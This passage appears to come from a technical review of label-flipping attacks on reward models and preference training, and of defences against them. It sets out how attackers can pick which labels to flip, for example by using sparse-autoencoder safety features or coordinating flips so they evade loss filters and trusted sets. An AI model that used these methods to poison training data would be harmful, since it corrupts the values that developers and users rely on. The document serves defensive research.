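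### Measured attacks on forests and boosted trees

The measured attacks on tree ensembles also come from classification. In a random forest, each tree trains independently and the trees vote. Calzavara and colleagues extend Timber from one tree to a forest by averaging, across the trees, its estimate of how much work retraining would take, and by measuring each flip's damage to the whole forest. Their attacker flipped up to 10% of the labels, all from one class. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses members of a class or wrongly includes others.

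| Dataset | Clean | After Timber | With neighbour relabelling | With bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spam | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Neighbour relabelling changes a label when most similar items have the opposite one. Bagging trains many copies of the model on small subsets of the data and takes a vote. Calzavara and colleagues chose the best settings for each defence, but the breast cancer data was the only dataset on which either one restored the original score. They suggest that the classes in that dataset are easy to tell apart, since a single split scores 0.95.

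Random flips did so little damage at these rates that Calzavara and colleagues left them out of their results.

Results for boosted trees are scarcer and less consistent. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that a random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of labels were flipped, while a gradient boosting machine held up well. One might expect the opposite, because boosting focuses on errors. One possible reason is that the forest's trees were deep enough to memorise individual labels, while the boosted model added many small corrections. The software may matter too. In exploratory tests for *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026), outliers affected LightGBM considerably more than XGBoost, another gradient boosting program. Unlike a flipped preference label, however, an outlier in regression can be arbitrarily large.

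Timber's shortcut doesn't work on gradient-boosted trees. One flip can change an early tree, which changes the errors that every later tree fits, so the attacker can't retrain just one branch. Calzavara and colleagues leave an attack on boosted trees to future work and note that targeted attacks on tree ensembles of any kind have received little study.

### Boosted reward models

Nobody appears to have published an attack on a boosted reward model. Sun and colleagues varied the amount of annotation error in their experiments, but they modeled annotators as most likely to err when two responses are close in quality, a pattern an attacker has no reason to follow.

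Rudin and Schapire (2009), in *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost*, proved that when every item is simply good or bad, the two algorithms eventually do equally well on the training data, both at classifying and at ranking. Evidence about AdaBoost is therefore relevant to RankBoost in that setting. Preference data usually don't divide this way, since a response can beat one rival and lose to another.

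The rank-by-distance attack of Wu and colleagues would work unchanged against a boosted ensemble. With enough rounds, such an ensemble can fit nearly all its training labels, as their neural network did on the product data. The number of flips needed might therefore be closer to the network's 225 than to the linear model's 450. Training an ensemble on the same comparisons would be an easy way to test this.

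## Whether people can find a planted error in a transparent reward model

Suppose a developer fits the linear model from the supplement example after an attacker has flipped twelve labels. Anyone who prints the formula can see that recommending the supplement adds 1.39 to a response's score. To deal with the error, the reader still has to notice that term among the others, judge that the preference is wrong, and trace it to the labels that caused it. Transparency helps a lot with noticing and somewhat with tracing. It helps much less with judging, because the formula shows only what the model learned, and the reader needs another source to know what it should have learned.

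### Odd rules in a tree that nobody attacked

The reward tree that Bewley and colleagues analysed for their chasing task has 17 leaves, few enough to print on one page. The labels came from a known reward function, which Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, give in full. Each step of the flight earns

$$-\big(\lvert\text{distance}-20\rvert + 10\times\text{line-of-sight error} + 5\times\text{roll} + 100\times[\text{altitude}<50]\big)$$

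where the last bracket equals 1 below the minimum altitude and 0 otherwise. The tree could test any of 30 features, including distances, angles and speeds. The true reward uses four of them.

A learned reward can contain unexpected rules without an attack, and those rules are not necessarily faults. Nobody had tampered with the labels here, yet the tree differs from the true reward in several places. It learned the altitude limit, but the smallest distance in any of its rules is 43.3, so it has no rule about the ideal distance of 20. It also uses features that the true reward leaves out, including in a rule that penalises the aircraft for moving away from its target. Someone looking for planted rules might well have flagged this one, but Bewley and colleagues suggest that it may help the agent learn. An agent trained on this tree did slightly better than one trained on the true reward.

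Reward models for language have many odd preferences too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found biases related to length, overconfidence and agreement with the user in five current models, and that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspected faults from the explanations it generated for just 50 scored pairs of responses. Someone looking for one planted preference would have to distinguish it from many accidental ones.

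A reader can also notice a rule without learning how widely it applies. One leaf of the aircraft tree mixed ordinary steps with several that had a very low true reward, and Bewley and colleagues think an ideal tree would have split it again, perhaps at the altitude limit. A reader who saw the altitude rule in one branch could wrongly assume it covered the others.

Bewley and colleagues found the tree's strangest leaf, which was based on a single step, by plotting the tree's score for every step against the true reward. A developer who works with human labels has no true reward to plot. Counting the steps in each leaf would also have exposed this one, since one step out of about 4,000 is very little evidence for a rule. But it wouldn't expose a planted rule based on as much data as the genuine rules.

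Judging a rule can take detailed knowledge of how the data was produced. In an experiment by Bewley and Lecue, a simulated car had to drive to a goal, but policies trained on human feedback sometimes did not move towards it. The reward tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor and, in some places, rewarded facing away from the goal. They traced the corridor rule to the simulator, which always starts the car facing right, so the goal had been roughly straight ahead in most of the successful runs. They knew to look for a fault because the car had already failed, and the cause was unbalanced data rather than false labels.

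### From a rule back to its labels

A reader can trace a reward tree fairly easily by following each leaf's score back through its trajectories to their labels. Bewley and colleagues used this method to narrow 1,000 comparisons down to the 49 between the low-altitude leaf and its neighbour. They suggest starting with trajectories that appear more than once, such as one that was preferred to two of the low-flying ones.

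But these 49 comparisons don't fully determine the leaf's score, and in the boosting example with comparisons A to D, the flipped label didn't involve the target. A developer who traces a rule only to the most direct evidence can therefore miss the labels responsible for it.

Tracing an error back to its source can also lead to labels that are all correct. The labels behind the single-step leaf rightly favoured a good trajectory, and the error came from giving its bad steps an equal share of the credit.

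In the supplement example, tracing leads to 20 comparisons, 16 of which now favour the supplement. Twelve of those 16 labels are false and four are honest, and the model doesn't show which are which. The developer has to suspect the rule before checking these labels, but relabelling 20 comparisons takes far less work than relabelling 10,000. If each new annotator has an 80% chance of preferring the response without the supplement, there is a 99.7% chance that most of the new labels will go against the planted rule.

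A tree's history can provide another clue. Bewley and Lecue recorded how each batch of labels changed their tree, so they could see when a rule first appeared. If an attacker had poisoned only one batch, the planted rule might have appeared with that batch. The later method regrows the tree from scratch after each update, which makes this history harder to follow.

In a 2023 paper, Bewley and colleagues propose learning a separate reward function for each expert to reveal biases and inconsistencies between them. A hostile annotator's reward tree might then stand out. This would require a record of who supplied each label and enough labels from each person to grow a tree.

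### Errors that a reader can't see

Some attacks work by removing a rule. In the supplement example, flipping six labels produces a 10–10 tie, so splitting on the supplement no longer helps the tree, and the accurate warning disappears without a false rule replacing it. A linear model would still list the feature with a weight of zero, but someone reading the tree has to think of the missing rule unprompted.

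A trigger can also be missing from the features that a reader sees. If a tree's 30 features don't include the trigger, the tree can only use other features that tend to vary with it, so the reader sees only those. A model can also have a readable formula but unreadable inputs. The linear reward model that Wu and colleagues attacked is a weighted sum, but its inputs are unnamed numbers from BERT, so a reader would learn almost nothing from the weights.

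Boosted ensembles have named features but too many rules to read. Three hundred trees the size of the aircraft tree would contain 4,800 splits. If every tree has only one split, the developer can add up the splits on each feature and draw them as a single curve, or 30 curves for 30 features. With two levels of splits, a rule can depend on a pair of features, and there are 435 pairs. With three levels, there are also 4,060 groups of three. A trigger in the prompt needs at least two levels because it has to change how the model scores something in the response. Limiting an ensemble to single splits therefore makes it readable and rules out this kind of backdoor, but it also prevents the model from learning legitimate rules that combine features.

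Summaries are easier to read but likely to leave out rare rules. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a preference dataset into written principles that people can inspect for bias. A short list of principles would probably omit a preference that concerns only 20 of 10,000 comparisons, because it explains so little of the dataset.

An attacker can also plant a rule that sounds reasonable. A reviewer might think a preference for longer answers is a preference for thoroughness and approve it, or assume that annotators had good medical reasons to like the supplement. Reading the model offers little protection against such a rule unless the reviewer knows the subject well enough to disagree with it.

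### What happens when people read these models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people searched a transparent reward model for a planted error. In the closest work on reward trees, *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) read their own trees and found several accidental errors. In a differentiable tree, each split sends an input left or right with some probability, so the whole tree can be trained like a neural network.

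Kalra and Brown's clearest case is CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole without running off its track. The learned reward was a tree with three splits. It rewarded keeping the pole upright, but no split captured the limits of the track. In the random runs that supplied the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. Ordinary testing would have missed the fault, because a policy trained on this reward earned the maximum score of 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started near the edge, the policy scored 7.7, compared with 172 for one trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown noticed the missing rule, but they knew the true reward.

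Kalra and Brown also found errors in trees for two Atari games. In Breakout, the tree rewarded the absence of bricks, and they found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, the tree gave a high reward to states where the player was about to hit an enemy ship and none to states where the ship had just been hit. The screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys a ship and when the player loses a life, and the tree seemed to have failed to distinguish the two. Agents trained on it moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a neural reward model behaved the same way, but Kalra and Brown couldn't diagnose that model's error before training an agent.

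Kalra and Brown's trees became hard to read as they grew. In a tree for recognising the digits 0 to 9, they could see only some general trends. That tree had 16 leaves, one fewer than the aircraft tree, but each of its splits depends on all the pixels of an image, whereas each split in the aircraft tree tests one named feature. On the Atari games, typical scores were lower with the trees than with a neural network. The best results came from averaging over all the leaves, which makes it impossible to trace a reward to a few decisions.

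The best evidence on how ordinary readers handle a transparent model comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). It reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features.

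People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but people who saw a formula were worse at correcting a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this price than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

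The researchers suspected that the formula overloaded people with information, and the results of two changes to the procedure support this. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. When a note flagged an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A reviewer of a reward model could write down the expected preferences before opening the model, and software could flag leaves with little data. However, the participants were laypeople correcting individual predictions, and a trained auditor looking for bad rules might do much better.

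Studies of people reading reward functions also suggest that people need more than the formula. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners chose between reward functions with different kinds of help, and 64% of them least liked seeing the reward function alone. One participant said the example trajectories contained all the necessary information but could be very hard to go through on paper. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested 124 people with no background in AI. Those who saw both an agent's rewards and the parts of the scene that influenced it described its behaviour better than those who saw neither, but the most useful explanation varied with the situation and the person.

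Software can also choose what to show people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations. This might not expose a planted rule, because an attacker who flips enough labels can make the reward model quite confident. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) shows how a different course of action would have changed the reward. These explanations were informative but didn't give a full understanding of the reward function, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

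A direct test would be easy to set up. Researchers could train some trees on clean labels and others on poisoned ones, give them to readers without saying which is which, and count how many planted rules the readers find and how many legitimate rules they wrongly flag as planted.

### Reading a language-model reward model

A neural reward model can't be printed as a short list of rules, so early attempts to interpret one highlighted the parts of an input that affected its score. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found surprising rules this way, but the methods often highlighted irrelevant changes.

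A newer approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the reward model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Ideally, each entry, or feature, stands for one recognisable idea. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used one to study reward models they had trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. The reward models were based on Llama 3.2 and had 1 and 3 billion parameters. For the smaller model, the autoencoder turned 2,048 internal numbers into 16,384 features, of which only 64 could be nonzero at once.

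To find the features related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over all the preferred responses ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average total activity of a feature. GPT-4o then read examples of text that activated the highest-ranked features and rated how relevant each feature was to safety. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with the top rating. In a small test of whether such features affect scores, they multiplied the activity of one by five. The scores of preferred responses rose by 1.04 on average in 20 safety comparisons and by 0.02 in 20 ordinary chats.

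The constant $C$ stops rare features from getting high scores by chance, but it would also hide a rare planted preference. If a feature has 1% of the average activity, its score can't exceed 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01, even if it appears only in preferred responses, while the top feature scored 0.59.

Feature descriptions can also mislead. GPT-4o described that top feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material, yet the feature was more active in the responses people preferred, possibly because refusals often mention the harmful material in the request. A reader who trusted the description might conclude that the reward model rewarded harmful content. GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings exactly for over 80% of 500 randomly chosen features, but this comparison covered only relevance to safety, not whether a feature was good or bad.

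Similar work has the same difficulty. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) shows the weight of each feature in the final score. It labels one positively weighted feature "guidance and support", but two of the three examples printed for it are friendly closing lines, so the feature might just reward polite endings. In *SparseRM* (2025), only four of the ten features most useful for judging truthfulness were directly about whether a statement was correct.

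### The same features help an attacker

Shi and colleagues used their features to choose which labels to flip. For each response, they added up the activity of the safe features, subtracted that of the unsafe ones, and divided by the response's length. They scored each comparison by subtracting the rejected response's result from the preferred one's. They then flipped the labels on the highest-scoring comparisons, which give the clearest training signal for safety, and retrained the reward model. The table gives the retrained model's accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, in that order.

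| Choice of flips | 1B, 0.5% flipped | 1B, 5% flipped | 3B, 0.5% flipped | 3B, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.2 and 91.9 | 92.8 and 84.1 | 94.7 and 90.2 | 93.9 and 84.6 |
| Largest gap in reward | 89.9 and 88.8 | 77.7 and 57.5 | 93.2 and 86.6 | 81.1 and 54.5 |
| Autoencoder features | 83.1 and 89.1 | 71.8 and 91.3 | 86.9 and 90.8 | 75.1 and 90.5 |

With clean labels, the 1B model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat, and the 3B model scored 94.9 and 89.1. Flipping about 510 labels chosen by their features lowered the 1B model's safety score by nine points and barely changed its chat score. Choosing labels by the gap in reward, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did, lowered the safety score less and the chat score much more. Training the autoencoder and extracting the features took about 15 hours on a consumer graphics card, so an attacker who has the data needs little computing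 power to use this method.

The nine-point drop is the attack's best result at that rate. Shi and colleagues also tried 11 variations on the 1B model, such as reading a different layer or keeping a different number of features, and safety scores after 0.5% flips ranged from 83.4 to 90.7. At 5%, most of the variations did more damage than the main version. The attack is easier to detect than a narrow targeted error, because a developer who runs a safety benchmark would notice a nine-point drop.

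They used the same scores to clean the data, removing the lowest-scoring comparisons. Removing 4% (about 4,100) raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the 3B model. These gains are modest, given that flipping 0.5% of the labels at random also happened to raise the 1B model's score by 0.9. The method can also give good labels low scores. In one comparison with a negative score, a user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the annotator sensibly preferred writing advice to a refusal.

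Shi and colleagues cleaned only the original data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can find planted labels. It should work well against their own attack. Flipping a label swaps the two responses in the formula, which reverses the sign of the comparison's score. The comparisons with the highest scores therefore move to the bottom of the list, where a defender with the same features would remove them first. In practice, the defender's features would differ somewhat because they would come from a reward model trained on the poisoned data. A false preference for a food supplement would be much harder to find this way, because a comparison that activates none of the 32 safety features scores zero whether or not its label is flipped.

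## Screening the labels statistically

SAFER's cleaning method screens comparisons by their safety features alone. More general methods score every comparison statistically, for example by how unusual it looks or how badly the reward model fits it, and remove or down-weight those with suspicious scores. These methods can work without a record of who supplied each label.

### Removing outliers, removing high losses and adding noise

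Wu and colleagues tested three kinds of defence that researchers had designed for ordinary classification and regression.

Spectral outlier removal looks for comparisons with unusual content. It represents each comparison as a list of numbers with the winning outcome first, finds the direction in which these lists vary most, and removes the comparisons that lie furthest along it. In the supplement example, that direction would almost certainly reflect some feature other than the supplement, such as length. If 5,000 of the 10,000 comparisons differ by one unit of length and only 20 differ in the supplement, length has more than 200 times as much variance, so the method would mostly remove comparisons for their length.

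High-loss removal trains a reward model, discards the comparisons the model fits worst, and trains again. Wu and colleagues discarded 1.5 comparisons for every label the attacker had flipped, but a real developer wouldn't know how many labels were flipped. Even if this method caught every flip, a third of the comparisons it discarded would have honest labels.

ALIBI is a training method that uses differential privacy. It adds random noise to each label, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the original label from the noisy one and the model's current prediction. Suppose for simplicity that the noise reverses a quarter of the labels. If the model gives a 20% chance that people prefer the supplement, a noisy label in its favour raises the estimate only to 43%, so no single label has much effect.

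But ALIBI corrects only for the noise it adds. Twelve flips raise the share of recorded labels that favour the supplement from an honest 20% to 80%. The noise lowers that share to 65% on average, and the correction brings it back to 80%.

None of the defences tested made much difference on the language-model safety data, where the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels (about 90). At this poisoning rate, high-loss removal could discard about 135 comparisons. If the reward model misordered even a tenth of its 30,000 training comparisons, those 135 would be drawn from 3,000, most of them honestly labelled. Wu and colleagues did not test Meta-Sift, another method of removing outliers, because it needs repeated training, which was impractical for a model of that size.

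ALIBI did better elsewhere. It weakened the attacks considerably for two of the three simulated robots, while the other two defences mostly failed. On the Atari games, high-loss removal was about as good as ALIBI, and spectral removal was generally ineffective. ALIBI's best results were on product recommendations. With 450 labels (10%) flipped, it cut the attack's success from 100% to about 60% for promotion and about 40% for demotion. An attacker who can promote a product past about 60% of its rivals has still gained a lot.

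### Why coordinated flips have low loss

A false label has a high loss only while most of the relevant evidence contradicts it. The table shows the loss on each label in the supplement example as the attacker flips more of them.

| Flips | Labels for and against | Loss on each label for | Loss on each label against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 16 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 7 and 13 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 11 and 9 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
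| 12 | 16 and 4 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

After three flips, the labels in favour of the supplement have the higher loss, but four of those seven are honest. After seven flips, the honest labels against the supplement have a higher loss than the false ones. After twelve, a filter that discarded the four worst-fitting labels in this group would remove the only labels still against the supplement, leaving unanimous support. Even without an attack, the filter would discard the labels from the four people who honestly liked the supplement, and the model would learn that nobody likes it.

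Loss is even less informative when a reward model can fit all its training labels, including the false ones, as the neural network did on the product comparisons.

Honest and poisoned labelling can produce the same data. Suppose another developer asks people who like the supplement, and 16 of 20 honest labels favour it. Their dataset could be identical to the one with twelve flips. A rule that uses only the comparisons has to treat the two datasets alike, so if it repairs the poisoned one, it also overrules an honest preference in the other. To tell them apart, the developer needs outside information, such as a trusted sample or a limit on how many labels an attacker could have reached.

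*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) measured how much outside information can help protect a classifier from an attacker who adds training examples. It compared two filters that remove examples far from the centre of their class. One used the true centres, and the other estimated them from the poisoned data. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, with added examples equal to 30% of the clean data, the filter with the true centres kept the error rate to 4% or less. Against the other filter, the attacker could raise the error rate to 40% by shifting the estimated centres.

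Even a filter that used the true centres did not protect a classifier of film reviews, whose error rate rose from 12% to 23% with only 3% poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant features in text, which give the attacker more room to evade the filter. Flipped labels could be even harder to filter this way, because they leave the outcomes unchanged.

### Training methods for noisy labels

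Instead of removing comparisons, a developer can change the training loss so that false labels do less harm. One correction for random noise assumes that a fixed share ε of the labels is reversed. If $\ell(z)$ is the usual loss at a score gap of $z$, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Training on this loss has the same effect as replacing a recorded share $q$ with $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With ε = 0.1, this correction turns a recorded 74% back into the 80% that people expressed before random errors. But it strengthens whichever side has the majority of the recorded labels, so it also turns the attacker's 80% for the supplement into 87.5%.

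*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* treats false labels as rare outliers. One way to do this is to give each comparison its own adjustment to the score gap, with a penalty that keeps most adjustments at zero. This caps each label's influence on the scores. After twelve flips in the supplement example, each honest label against the supplement has an influence of 0.8 and each label in favour has an influence of 0.2. A cap of 0.5 therefore weakens only the honest labels, and the predicted share for the supplement again rises to 87.5%.

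*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) addresses label errors that depend on the content of the responses, such as a bias towards long answers. Its method, CNRPO, needs a small extra dataset for each suspected bias. The method trains the model to show the bias when a special trigger is present, much as an attacker would plant a backdoor. In the main training, a label that the biased behaviour already explains has less influence on the model's ordinary behaviour.

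They tested CNRPO on Llama-2-7B with flipped labels that favoured harmful answers. The table gives average harmfulness scores, where lower is better.

| Training method | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.51 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| DPO with the random-noise correction | 3.38 | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| CNRPO | 2.54 | 2.72 | 2.94 |

The improvement is clear, but the extra dataset contained examples of the same bias. A developer would therefore have to suspect a planted preference for a supplement before protecting against it.

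*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2025) offers provable guarantees using a different method. The method learns a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one, then trains a policy that does well under a pessimistic choice from that range. Pessimism could limit the promotion of an outcome that has little evidence behind it. It would probably help less against demotion, because the attacker then wants a low score and pessimism also lowers scores.

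### A guarantee against deliberate flips

Yang and colleagues call the defence described earlier Trim-K. It removes the $K$ comparisons whose flips could shift the gradient most. Their paper on robust DPO also introduces Soft-Trim-K, which keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight the more their flips could shift the gradient.

Let Δ be the largest possible error in the gradient, including the error from discarding honest data, and μ the smallest curvature of the loss. At every step of training, the weights stay within Δ/μ of those that ordinary DPO would have reached on clean labels. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their probability distributions differ, is at most ½(Δ/μ)². These bounds hold even against an attacker who knows the defence.

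The methods differ in what they require of the false labels and of the developer.

| Method | Assumption about false labels | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Random-noise correction | Independent reversals at one rate | The rate |
| Outlier model | Few, and at odds with the other labels | The strength of the penalty |
| CNRPO | They follow known biases | Examples of each bias |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | No more than $K$, chosen in any way | An upper limit $K$ |

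The guarantee for the trimming methods also requires a log-linear policy with fixed features and training that stays within a bounded region. Even then it can be very loose. In the main experiment, each response had 384 features. If the comparisons vary in all 384 directions, μ can't exceed about 0.0026, so with a gradient error of 0.1 the guarantee would allow the weights to move by 38 units, which is more than the 31 or so that the attack moved them with no defence.

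The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. In the targeted attack, the attacker aimed for a policy as far from the starting point as the policy trained on clean labels, but in the opposite direction. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean-label policy, so zero means no difference.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest possible effect | Targeted flips |
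|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a quadratic penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Random-noise correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO, which discounts high losses | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO, built for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

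The random-noise correction was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Under targeted flips, it left the policy nearly four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did. DR-DPO failed in a similar way. Yang and colleagues explain that once a model has fitted the false labels, the clean comparisons that contradict them have high losses, so discounting high losses can help the attacker.

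Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped comparisons and 27,768 honest ones. This lowered the poisoned share of the data from 30% to about 25%, but the policy ended up further from the clean one than with no defence. Adding the quadratic penalty, which keeps the weights near their starting point, reduced the divergence to 0.118, but the penalty alone had reduced it to 0.130.

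WDPO had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack, but its result was nearly the same in every column, including the one for clean labels. A method that learned very little from the labels would show the same pattern.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much harm the defenses do when the data is clean. With $K$ still set to 48,000, Trim-K discarded 30% of the honest comparisons. The divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K, 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.069 for the penalty. These are averages over many prompts and responses, so the divergence could be small even if nearly all the evidence on a rare question were lost.

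In smaller experiments on three datasets, each with 6,000 training comparisons, the defences with the penalty helped when 20% or 30% of the labels were false, but at 5% (300 flips) they did more harm than the attack.

| Dataset | DPO, 5% flipped | Trim-K with penalty, 5% | DPO, 20% flipped | Trim-K with penalty, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.038 |
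| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.066 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

Most of the attacks on language models in earlier sections flipped 5% of the labels or fewer, so a developer could easily use this defence and gain nothing. Choosing $K$ is also hard. The researchers tried choosing it by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a real developer wouldn't have. With 20% of the labels flipped and no penalty, trimming nothing worked best in 16 of 18 cases.

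The experiments also concern attacks on the policy as a whole. An attack that promoted one supplement would barely change the divergence, so a low figure is poor evidence of protection against a narrow error.

### Measuring each label's influence

A defender can adapt the calculation behind the gradient attack to estimate how each comparison affects a reward model's loss on a trusted set of comparisons:

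$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}\cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on training comparison $i$ and $H$ is the matrix of curvatures. A positive value means that giving the comparison more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made this practical for a reward model based on Llama-3-8B by compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11 hours and the influence calculation took another 92 seconds.

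Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped some of the labels to favour either long answers (984 labels, or 6.56%) or sycophantic ones that flatter or agree with the user (about 626, or 4.17%). The trusted sets contained good answers without the bias being tested. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen flipped comparison is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one. The AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for detectors based on distance or the model's uncertainty. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. A trusted set from a different dataset lowered the AUC to 0.62.

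An AUC of 0.80 still means many false alarms when flips are rare. If the scores of flipped and unflipped comparisons follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half the flips would also flag about 12% of the honest labels. In the length experiment, it would flag 492 flips and about 1,640 honest labels. With 90 flips in 30,000 comparisons, it would flag 45 flips and about 3,500 honest labels.

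The best direct measurement of false positives uses the original human labels in HH-RLHF. Min and colleagues had people check the 100 comparisons that their method ranked as most harmful when the trusted set favoured concise answers, along with 100 chosen at random.

| Comparisons checked | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

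The method found mislabelled comparisons at more than three times the random rate. But deleting all 100 flagged comparisons would remove 38 correct labels along with 47 wrong ones, and reversing them would be barely worthwhile, since it would correct 47 labels but make 38 others wrong. The method is more useful for deciding which comparisons to show to another person.

Influence also depends on what the trusted set covers. In the supplement example after twelve flips, a trusted comparison that goes against the supplement would give all 16 labels favouring the supplement the same harmful influence. Deleting them would remove the planted rule but also discard four honest labels. If no trusted comparison involved the supplement or anything related to it, all 20 labels would have zero influence. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by poisoning labels on subjects that the trusted set omits.

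### Agreement among reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust the labels on which the models disagree. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models and uses each to check the comparisons selected for training by the other. With 40% noise in the labels, this method improved results on RewardBench by up to 9.94 points.

Models trained on the same poisoned data can learn the same error. Suppose a developer splits the 20 supplement comparisons at random between two models. After twelve flips, only four labels oppose the supplement, so they can't be a majority in either group of ten, and both models learn to favour it. After seven flips, the two groups would have opposite majorities 37% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore a better check on a minimal attack than on a stronger one, much like pruning a reward tree.

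*COBRA*, the consensus system of Haider and colleagues (2025), sorts feedback into trusted and suspicious groups and gives more weight to the group whose scores are more consistent. With corrupted feedback, it raised accuracy from 48% to 73%. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters. Consistency is a reasonable sign of quality if corruption makes feedback erratic, but attackers who coordinate their answers can be more consistent than honest people. COBRA also uses trusted sources as an anchor, and its protection against such attackers would depend mainly on those sources.

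*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates each annotator's reliability and has the model prioritise comparisons with a strong consensus. Weighting by agreement in this way reduces the influence of careless labels, but it may also reduce the influence of honest annotators who consistently want something different from the majority.

Some loss of this kind may be unavoidable. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the policy towards what they want. They show that with existing methods, even one such annotator can cause arbitrarily large harm to the group's welfare. A strategyproof method would remove the incentive to lie, but they prove that in the worst case any such method performs $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is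 the number of annotators. For a group the size of InstructGPT's, that is a factor of about 40. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss on ordinary preference data.

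## Tracing labels to their sources

After twelve flips, the supplement data could be identical to an honest dataset from people who like the supplement, so no calculation on the comparisons alone can distinguish the two, but knowing who supplied the labels can help. If a developer assigns the 10,000 comparisons at random to 70 annotators, the 20 about the supplement should go to 17 or 18 different people, and the chance that anyone gets four or more of them is only about 1%. A developer who finds that three accounts supplied 12 of the 20 has good reason to investigate those accounts, whatever the labels look like. Finding such a pattern requires provenance, a record of who produced each comparison, when and by what route.

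### Who can supply a label

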